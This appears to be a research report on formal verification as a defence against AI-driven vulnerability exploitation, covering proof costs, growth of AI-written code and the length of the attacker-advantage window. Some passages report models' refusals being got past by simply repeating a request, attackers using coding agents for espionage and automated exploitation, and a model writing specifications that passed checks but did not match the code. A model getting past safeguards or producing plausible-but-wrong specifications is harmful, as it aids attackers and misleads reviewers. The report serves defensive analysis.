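Prices are still falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. The price of reading new text and of writing fell by 20%, and the price of rereading fell by 60%. If every price had fallen by 20%, the model would have to use a quarter fewer tokens to cost 40% less (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). The actual reduction in tokens may be smaller because rereading fell further in price. If proofs count as typical work, a proof that costs $5,500 with Opus 5.5 would have cost about $9,200 with Opus 5 a few months earlier.

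### One flaw or a whole class

Finding flaws in similar code also costs roughly a few thousand dollars. The teams in DARPA's final spent about $5,000 per distinct flaw, including patches, and the search of OpenBSD cost several hundred dollars per finding. If a flaw costs $600 to find, a $5,500 proof costs about as much as finding nine flaws.

But the $600 buys only one flaw. An attacker may need nothing more, while a defender learns only that there was at least one. The $5,500 buys a proof that no input below 64 MB can cause a crash or memory error through one entry point in the repaired copy of the library. That price includes finding and repairing such flaws, because the proof can't succeed until they are gone.

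To get similar confidence by searching, a defender would have to keep paying for more rounds after flaws stopped turning up. In the earlier example with 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 99% confidence took 180 rounds. If each round cost $1,000, the search would cost $180,000.

In other ways, the comparison makes proofs look better than they should. A bug hunter can look anywhere in a library and can also notice a faulty password check, which the theorem about crashes does not cover. A defender who stops a search early still knows about the flaws already found, whereas an unfinished proof gives no guarantee, though work on it may have exposed some bugs.

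Cost estimates for all open-source software are too uncertain to show whether proving it correct would be cheaper than patching it. *patching all security relevant open source software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that finding and fixing most of the vulnerabilities would cost about $1.9 billion. That would pay for about 345,000 proofs at $5,500 each. But the post's 90% interval runs from $31 million to $168 billion, and nobody knows how many proofs the software would need.

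### What people still have to do

With AI, writing a proof takes much less work than deciding what it should prove. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the program can run out of memory, and which operations must not be interrupted. A model can suggest answers, but the right ones depend on what the queue is for.

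Models also tend to describe the program they expect instead of the one they were given. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd uses a method called Raft to get several machines to agree. Claude's specification passed every check, but it was essentially the one from the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. In a similar test, a model's specification kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Across the leading models, nearly all specifications were formally well written, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time. Having another model review the specifications isn't enough, because AI judges in a separate study missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

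So people have to read the specifications, which takes time. Dalal estimates that a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. Much of the work at Succinct went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them easily. Claude also failed to find a workable definition of "interactive protocol", so the researchers designed one. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand and using the model only for the proofs.

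*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in DeepMind's Signal project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked alone. If an expert could review 50 lines an hour at $150 an hour, reviewing the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model would take 520 hours and cost $78,000. At the rate of the Fermat proof and the prices of Opus 5.5, writing the 6.5 million lines of proof would cost about $60,000. If AI became ten times cheaper, the total would fall only from $138,000 to $84,000, because the cost of expert review would stay the same.

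The figures for the reviewer are assumptions, but whatever their values, human work makes up more of the total price as proofs get cheaper. Keles also worries about the supply of reviewers. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps 1,000. People used to trust a project like seL4 partly because other experts had examined it for years, and there aren't enough experts to do that for a thousand times as many projects.

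One remedy is for people to review a single rule that generates specifications, instead of reviewing each specification. OSS-Verify does this by turning any fuzzing harness into a theorem. Theorem Labs did it for translations, with the rule that the new version must be equivalent to the old one. The rule itself can still be wrong. For example, under a simple definition of equivalence, any two true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a correct translation of "this compiler is correct". The developers needed a stricter definition that also compares the structure of the statements. Even then, a translated program that is equivalent to the old one has all the same bugs.

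### Modelling old systems

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes how hard it is to define exactly what programs mean in COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still use. Each vendor has its own version, and a 1990s attempt to formalise the language covered only 40% of it.

Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem. Keles sees this as an advantage but notes that the models of the processor and of Linux are large and need checking themselves. The models also cover only some of the machines in use. Zellic took about six weeks to go from starting its x86 project to a first published proof, which applies to one specific processor. A model for the next processor should take less work, so the effort matters most for rare or old machines.

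### Who would use the proved version?

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists several reasons why users might keep running an old program even if a proved one were free. Developers whose programs used OpenSSL would have had to change their code to use miTLS, because its functions work differently. Programs compiled with CompCert can be slower, because nobody has verified some of the optimisations that other compilers use. Mozilla hesitated over the HACL* code partly because its style didn't match the rest of Firefox.

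AI can remove some of these obstacles, for example by giving proved code the same functions as the program it replaces, but it can't do much about who pays. If one company funds a proof of a popular library, its competitors get the same protection for nothing, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Proving the correctness of a library that people already use avoids most of the work of switching to new software. OSS-Verify's theorems are about the existing code with some repairs, so users would get the proved code through a normal update. But until the maintainers accept the repairs, the proof applies only to a copy that hardly anyone runs.

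## Can proofs keep up with the growth of AI-written code?

A proof applies to one version of a program. When programmers change or add code, someone has to update the proof, or the new code is unproved. Easier proofs will therefore raise the share of code that is proved only if people and AI agents can prove code about as fast as they write and change it.

### How much code does AI write?

The broadest figures come from GitHub, the largest website where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and projects merge the pull requests they accept. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year to 30 September 2026. Developers made 34.3 billion commits that year, up from 12.9 billion the year before, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).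 Projects merged 1.3 billion pull requests, up from 402 million two years earlier.

AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests in September, compared with 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. These numbers imply that the total rose from about 108 million in March to at most 275 million in September:

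110 million / 0.4 = 275 million

Pull requests that didn't start with a detected agent also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of these may be the work of agents too, because GitHub treats its count of agent use as a minimum. The 40% figure doesn't mean AI wrote 40% of the code, since a pull request can change one line or thousands.

GitHub's monthly totals are harder to compare. The company counted 7.38 billion commits in September, but Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* quotes it saying monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The two figures are probably based on different definitions.

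Some AI companies report much higher shares for their own code. Anthropic told investors in October that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code is used without human edits. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had largely stopped writing code by hand, but these were personal statements rather than company counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all sell coding tools, so high figures are good advertising for them.

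### Lines written and lines in use

Attackers can't exploit code that nobody runs, so the amount of code in use matters more for security than the amount written. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and main systems. The share exceeded 90% only when Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code.

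If the eightfold and 45-fold increases measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted. A script that a researcher runs once and deletes may count as a contribution, but it doesn't add to the code that customers rely on.

GitHub has a similar gap, with commits growing sixfold in a year while merged pull requests grew fourfold, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Even merged changes may belong to projects that nobody uses.

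### How many flaws come with the code?

Schneier wrote in April 2026 that programs AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities. He blames the models, which were trained on large amounts of insecure code, and users who don't understand security. He gives no measurements, and EconoTimes notes that GitHub's figures don't measure software quality either.

Schneier also says that models are getting better at writing secure code, and that AI tools for finding vulnerabilities make it easier to train them to do so. But the number of new flaws depends on the amount of code as well as on its quality:

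new flaws = new lines × flaws per line

If the amount of code grows by a factor of g, the number of flaws per line has to fall by 1 − 1/g just to keep the number of new flaws constant. Using the growth figures above as rough values of g gives:

| Measure of growth | Factor (g) | Required fall in flaws per line |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests on GitHub, over two years | 3.2 | 69% |
| Code shipped per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 88% |
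| Code contributed per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 45 | 98% |

A model that makes half as many mistakes per line as the programmers it replaces, but writes eight times as much code, would produce four times as many flaws. Proofs would prevent the kinds of flaws they rule out however much code is written, but only if all of it has a proof.

### How an edit breaks a proof

A change to proved code can break its proof. The proof of the function that copies a message into a 64-byte buffer relied on the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64, where n is the length of the message and i is the number of bytes copied. Suppose an agent makes the function faster by copying eight bytes at a time. For a 60-byte message, i now goes from 56 to 64, which is more than n, so the invariant is false and the old proof fails.

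The new code still never writes outside the buffer. Since i is always a multiple of eight and the function continues only while i is less than n, the last copy starts no later than position 56 and ends no later than position 63. The theorem stays the same, and the agent can repair its proof with a new invariant, that i is a multiple of eight and at most 64.

However, the faster function can also read up to seven bytes past the end of a short message and copy whatever is there. The original theorem allows this because it covers only writes. The agent could repair the proof and still introduce a leak, so somebody has to notice that the edit has made it important to prove that reads stay within the message too.

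A new feature can require a new specification. If the function has to accept messages in two parts, checking that each part is at most 64 bytes is no longer enough, because two parts of 40 bytes would overflow the buffer. Somebody also has to decide what should happen if the second part never arrives.

A full description of a program's behaviour has to change whenever the intended behaviour does, but a narrow property such as "this program never crashes" remains a sensible requirement after almost any edit. OSS-Verify can generate the theorem for the new version automatically, so an agent only has to repair the proof.

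Edits by AI agents may also affect more proofs at once. Rojas reports that about 87% of pull requests started by agents change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. In Philipp's project, an agent repeated the same logic for different versions of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM instead of writing it once. Anyone who later corrects that logic would have to fix each copy and prove the fix there.

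### Proved code as a stock

Suppose a company has a million lines of proved code and changes 50,000 of them each month. If its agents can re-prove only 40,000 of the changed lines, the amount of unproved code grows by 10,000 lines a month. After a year, up to 120,000 lines have no valid proof.

The growth slows if the edits are spread evenly over the program, because some of them then affect lines that were already unproved. Once 200,000 lines are unproved, a typical month's edits affect 40,000 proved lines and 10,000 unproved ones. The agents prove 40,000 lines, so the stock stops growing. Coverage settles at 80%, the share of changed lines that the agents prove:

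40,000 / 50,000 = 80%

If AI triples the number of edits but the agents still prove only 40,000 lines a month, coverage eventually falls to 27%. If proving triples too, coverage stays at 80%. So faster proving doesn't increase long-run coverage if edits increase by the same factor.

These figures are optimistic in one way. They count only the lines that change, but an edit to one function can also invalidate proofs about other functions that call it.

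The result is much better if all new code arrives with a proof. Take the earlier company with 10,000 proved lines out of a million, whose coverage rose only to 1.3% as it added 500,000 lines. If it had proved all the new lines, coverage would have reached 34%:

(10,000 + 500,000) / 1,500,000 = 34%

The 990,000 old unproved lines would remain, but their number would no longer grow. It would shrink if the company also proved every old line that it changed. If the company edited 5% of the lines each month, spread evenly across the program, half of these lines would be gone after about 14 months. Real edits tend to concentrate on a few active parts of a program, so the oldest code could stay unproved for much longer.

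### Can agents write code and proof together?

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* argues that AI agents should both write code and prove it correct, using programming languages designed for proofs. An agent that does both knows what it has just written and can choose a design that is easy to prove correct, while someone who proves old code without changing it has to work with the existing design.

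Philipp's 78,000 lines of security software are the most extensive example of this practice in this report. The agent started from a standard or a description in ordinary language and wrote the tests, specifications, code and invariants. When a proof failed, it had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant or a limit of the prover. An edit that breaks a proof requires the same diagnosis. After each project, the agent recorded its lessons in a file of instructions for the next one.

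Philipp supervised the agents but wrote none of the code, specifications or proofs. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and a prototype of SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write comparable code and prove it free of run-time errors, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. This reduced the human work by a factor of about 40, or 20 with a generous allowance for reviewing the results and preparing the instructions.

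This is a single comparison with a human developer. Philipp's figures don't show how much more it costs to have agents write code with a proof than without one, which is what a company that already uses agents would want to know.

There is less evidence on repairing proofs after changes. For the 7,800-line compiler proof in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, the researcher asked Claude to adapt the technique of an earlier proof about a related part of the compiler. The researcher later had models extend the new proof twice, once to show that the compiler also preserves the behaviour of programs that run forever, and once to cover a more complex source language. Both attempts succeeded, "but not without frustration and limitations". GPT-5.4 was considerably better at these extensions than the Claude model that had written the 7,800-line proof.

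An agent's translation of the xv6 proof into Lean also suggests that agents can rework very large proofs. But the models that Ma and colleagues trained rarely managed to prove programs based on changes to real Python projects, though the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

None of these projects followed a proved program through months of ordinary edits. Researchers could test this by replaying a year of changes to a proved program with a public history and letting an agent repair the proof after each one. They should record the cost of each repair and how often the agent needs a person to change the specification.

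Speed could also be a problem. Checking all of Philipp's proofs takes hours, and a busy project may accept many changes in that time. A developer can reduce the delay by checking only the affected parts, though this again depends on how well the program divides into modules. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* says that tools for connecting models to proof assistants are still immature, and that better ones could make repairs much faster.

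The same essay raises concerns about relying on commercial models, whose price and availability can change without warning. This matters more for maintenance than for a first proof. If a company lost access to the model that maintains a proof of a million lines, its staff would have little chance of repairing the proof by hand, and every later edit to the code would reduce the proof's coverage.

### Who asks for a proof?

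Most developers have never asked for a proof that their code is correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes verification as a small, niche field. OSS-Verify, one of the largest proof projects so far, includes 123 libraries, while projects on GitHub merge an average of 3.5 million pull requests a day.

Even people who want proofs often ask for narrow ones. In Philipp's collection, the programs for secure connections and messaging make up about 25,500 of the 78,000 lines. The proofs show that these programs are free of run-time errors, but not that they follow their protocols or keep messages secret.

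AI also lets people who can't program create software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Few of them could review a formal specification, and those who have never heard of memory errors are unlikely to ask for a proof of memory safety.

Developers of coding agents could get around this by making some proofs the default. Properties such as "never writes outside a buffer" need little or no input from the user, so an agent could prove them without being asked. Projects could also refuse to merge any change that breaks an existing proof. Rojas notes that agent-started pull requests go through the same review as all others, so that review could enforce the rule. But somebody would have to pay for the extra tokens and accept the delay, even though users usually can't tell a proved program from an unproved one.

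### Programs that attackers never see

Much of the new code may need proofs less urgently than its volume suggests. Schneier expects people to have AI write "instant software" for a single task, such as a custom spreadsheet program, and then delete it. An attacker can download an open-source library or buy a commercial program and spend as long as they like searching it for flaws, but a program that exists only on one company's network is much harder to study. If the company deletes it after a day, an attacker has only that day to exploit it.

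Private programs also differ from each other, so a flaw in one may not exist in the next. An attacker who spends $600 finding a flaw in a popular library can use it against millions of machines, but spending the same amount on a private program gives access to one victim at most. This protection would weaken if many people asked the same model for similar programs and it made the same mistake in all of them. Attackers could then generate a similar program with that model and look for the mistake there.

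Schneier names two exceptions. Many instant programs will stay on networks for a long time, perhaps because nobody remembers to remove them. And when people upload their programs to shared tool libraries, attackers can download and analyse them like any other public code. A temporary program that becomes part of a company's daily work needs the same testing, maintenance and possibly proofs as permanent software.

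Secrecy also protects only the new code. A private program that opens PDF files will probably use an existing library to read them, and it runs on the same operating system as other programs. An attacker can exploit a known flaw in that library by sending a malicious file, without seeing the program that calls it. Each new private program that uses the library therefore adds to the number of people who benefit from a proof that the library is correct.

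## How long would a dangerous transition last?

A proof of a popular library protects people only once they run the proved version, and attackers can use AI in the meantime. The transition period is the time between attackers widely having AI that finds and exploits flaws and owners having proved, repaired or replaced the software that attackers can reach. Its length depends on four delays:

- from a laboratory's model to one that attackers can use freely
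- from a known flaw to an installed fix
- from a possible proof to a finished one
- from proved code to its use on real machines.

### When the period opens and closes

A reasonable starting date for the transition is the day anyone can download a model that writes working exploits for current software, because no company can then monitor the model's users or cut them off. By this measure, the transition began around September 2026 with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

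In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers an earlier Z.ai model, released in June, the turning point. Until then, attackers who wanted a capable AI agent had to use a company's service, which logged what they did. If anyone later discovered the attack, the logs would show its methods and targets. Saxe thinks that this risk deterred many attackers and that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, removes it.

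The period has no single end, because each system becomes safe at a different time. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can both exploit a program's flaws and prove a repaired version correct. Defenders need P months to finish the proof and D months to get the proved version onto their machines, while attackers need L months to get a similar model. The machines are then in danger for

W = P + D − L

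months, or not at all if the result is negative. With P = 3, D = 24 and L = 6, the danger lasts 21 months. Instant proofs would shorten it only to 18, but installing the proved version within three months would remove it.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with older closed models that perform about as well. On short security tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

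Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in security, and The Decoder reports a Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months. Open models seem to trail a little further in security than in general ability, where Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

An average lag may not apply after a sudden jump, but defenders got little more than the usual head start after the leap that Mythos Preview made in April. AISI had warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match that leap, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at security tasks than the strongest closed American models. But by October, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, came close to Mythos Preview at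 writing exploits.

If open models remain four to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. The blogger jyn was more cautious, predicting that same September that Z.ai would probably have such a model within a year. Z.ai would need to improve a lot, since jyn gives ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 54.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

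Once a model's weights are public, its developer's safeguards offer little protection. AISI got past the few refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, by repeating the request. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The lag also protects only against attackers who depend on open models. A government that builds its own leading model, or a criminal who gets past a company's safeguards, doesn't have to wait.

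### What did Project Glasswing buy?

Anthropic tried to lengthen defenders' head start by restricting Mythos Preview to the companies and open-source developers in Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues say this was meant to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Wide access would have been risky, because Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

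Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch these flaws. GLM-5.3 arrived before most of that work was done. Even in November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

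Outsiders can't easily tell how much the partners achieved. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months. Anthropic claimed that maintainers had fixed 421 findings. The main ledger, however, listed only 82 entries with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a published flaw, and 77 GitHub advisories. A separate ledger for CVE numbers listed 70, and another for GitHub advisories listed 49. Some fixes may never get a public identifier, so the mismatch doesn't prove the claim false. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates don't show when each finding became public.

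Restricted release also helps some owners much more than others. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie point out that models do best on software like that in their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. The makers of this software were among the first to get access. Mythos is probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, but an attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for this weakness. Schneier and Lie therefore want access for outside researchers and specialists too, and object to a private company deciding which infrastructure gets protection first.

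### From a published flaw to an installed fix

By May 2025, the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The centre expected AI to shorten this time further, and later experiments support that. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, the model built working exploits from eight of them on its own. It also built eight attacks from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

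Installation is much slower on some machines than on others. Firefox updates itself every week, but jyn notes that an update to a critical system may require a site visit, or a staged rollout to avoid an outage. There seems to be no good measurement of how long a fix in a common library takes to reach most of the devices that contain it. A fix can take almost two decades to spread, as it did for the FreeBSD routine that MIT had fixed in its own copy in 2007.

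A defender who relies on fixes has to win this race again whenever a better model finds flaws that its predecessor missed. Suppose a better model appears every six months and attackers get its equivalent six months later:

| Time from new model to installed fixes | When attackers can use the newly found flaws |
|---|---|
| 5 months | never |
| 9 months | 3 months out of every 6 |
| 12 months or more | always |

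The table optimistically assumes that defenders find every flaw the attackers will find. For a defender who always takes a year, the transition doesn't end until new models stop finding serious flaws. Schneier and Lie similarly expect every release of a model as strong as Mythos to bring a new danger.

### From a possible proof to a machine that runs it

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicted that proving whole programs correct would take years even with AI. If AI makes the work ten times faster, a program of 100,000 lines would still need 200 person-years. Forty people would take five years if they could divide the work perfectly.

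The essay's estimate of a three- to tenfold speed-up is based on very mixed evidence. Results in mathematics competitions suggested that AI could be about 100 times faster than people. In programming, AI made people 56% faster in one study and 19% slower in another. The essay describes a 20-fold speed-up as possible within three years if the optimistic trend continues, but gives a lower range as its estimate.

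Several projects in 2026 took far less time than this suggests. DeepMind finished its Signal proofs in four weeks, Zellic published its first x86 proof after about six weeks, and the xv6 proof took 102 days. These projects covered small programs or a limited set of properties, so they show that P can be weeks or months for such targets. Nobody has yet shown the same for the full behaviour of a program with 100,000 lines.

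Getting proved code into use can take much longer. Leroy described the verified CompCert compiler in 2009, but its developers didn't announce its first certification credit in critical avionics software until 2026. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that operators of critical infrastructure can be very reluctant to install even urgent security patches, let alone completely new code. And a proof about a current program doesn't protect a machine that runs an old one. Similarly, jyn points out that a patched Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

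If the maintainers of an existing library release the proved version as a normal update, D is the same as for any other patch.

### What attackers have done so far

Attackers were using AI agents before the best open models arrived. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group probably used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

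In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that a criminal group wanted to use the exploit in a mass attack, but had made mistakes that probably interfered with the plan. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for administering computers. A proof that this tool never crashes probably wouldn't have ruled out the flaw.

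By November, attackers had handed more of the work to AI. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed and criminal groups were using teams of AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack faster. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that failed to break into a target for a day and then exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application. Cairn, a freely available security testing tool, directed the agents.

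Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks that used AI agents the same month. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Victims are more likely to notice and report successful attacks, so the share of all such attacks that succeed may be lower than 80%.

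The best evidence of a wider increase comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives its main figures:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |

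The number of exploited flaws rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6, an increase of 67%. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison. Both increases look large next to earlier changes in exploited zero-days, a narrower category. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

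Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, rather than to many more new zero-days. It thinks AI may be helping them compare patched and unpatched versions of software, as the experiments on Firefox and Windows showed it can. But the figures don't prove that AI caused the increase. They also count flaws rather than victims, and one flaw can affect a single company or a million machines.

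Attackers still exploit only a tiny share of the vulnerabilities researchers disclose. If disclosures never fell below January's level, researchers disclosed at least 40,000 in the eight months, and attackers had exploited at most about one in 290 of them. Many of the rest may be too minor or too hard to exploit, and attackers may use some of them later.

### Which forecasts has 2026 overtaken?

The best-known forecasts concern who will win in the end. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to benefit defenders more than attackers eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They compare AI to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, but also became an important tool for defenders. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, written for Google in April 2026, deSouza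 says that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk". Buterin also called the problem transitional.

Nothing that happened in 2026 could have contradicted these forecasts, because "eventually" has no deadline. The comparison with fuzzers shows that a tool can go from helping attackers to helping defenders, but not how soon AI will do so. All three forecasters also have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic and Google sell AI models and Buterin's Ethereum depends on secure software.

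Forecasts about what attackers will be able to do are easier to check. In May 2025, NCSC considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before the end of its forecast period in 2027, and expected skilled attackers to stay involved. AI now seems more capable than NCSC expected. In AISI's simulations, models completed attacks on whole networks without human help, although these networks had no active defenders. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", a level defined by what a model can do without human guidance. The attacks reported in November 2026 are less conclusive, because exploiting flaws automatically is only part of an attack, and people may have chosen the targets or stepped in later.

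NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Downloadable models have made that much less certain. Its forecast of a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI and the many that don't has held up better. Later official advice has focused on speed. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urges organisations to patch faster because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

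Several projects have already exceeded the estimated three- to tenfold speed-up for proofs, at least where the theorem was narrow or the specification already existed. The estimate may still be right for large programs that have no specification.

### Three ways it could go

The length of the transition depends mainly on how far AI-written proofs spread and how quickly owners install the results. The three scenarios below assume that attackers are six months behind the leading laboratories. They also assume that phones and cloud servers get new code within six months of its release, and industrial equipment within ten years. These are round numbers for illustration, and the formula gives the time during which attackers could exploit the code that eventually gets a proof:

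| Scenario | Time to a useful proof | Phones and cloud servers | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs only for small cores | 1 year | 1 year | 10.5 years |
| Routine proofs for common libraries | 3 months | 3 months | almost 10 years |
| Proofs held up by specifications | 3 years | 3 years | 12.5 years |

If only small cores such as kernels, sandboxes and encryption libraries get proofs, a phone's core would be safe after a year, but its browser, office programs and other software would still depend on fixes. If fixes take three months to write and six to install, attackers could use newly found flaws in these programs half of the time. Installing fixes would then be the most important delay. The danger to users would also depend on how well the proved core contains a program that attackers have taken over.

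**Routine proofs for common libraries.** In this scenario, AI agents prove each new release correct, and maintainers publish the proved code as a normal update. Phones and cloud servers would be at risk only briefly. For industrial equipment, deployment would cause almost all of the delay, so halving the proof time would shorten a ten-year period of danger by only six weeks. Its owners would do better to disconnect it from outside networks where they can, which the Five Eyes agencies also recommend, according to Mishcon de Reya.

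AI can write proofs within days, but experts need years to specify what programs should guarantee and to review the theorems. Proofs that programs never crash might become common while flaws in logins and permissions remain. Even a model that wrote proofs ten times faster would hardly shorten the transition for phones, because people would still have to write and review the specifications.

Maintainers' use of proofs would distinguish these three scenarios better than the number of proofs published each year, which could be high in all of them. Proofs are becoming routine if maintainers include them in their normal releases and keep them valid after each change, for compression and image libraries as well as for kernels and encryption. OSS-Verify covers many ordinary libraries, but its proofs apply to repaired copies, so it doesn't yet meet this test.

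The flaws that attackers exploit would also help show what is prolonging the transition. If attackers stop finding memory errors in proved libraries but keep bypassing logins in the same software, specifications are probably the obstacle. If most attacks use flaws in programs outside the proved core, proofs haven't spread far enough. If attackers mainly exploit flaws already fixed in the latest version, the problem is slow deployment. To measure that delay directly, software makers could publish the share of machines running each version one month, six months and a year after its release.
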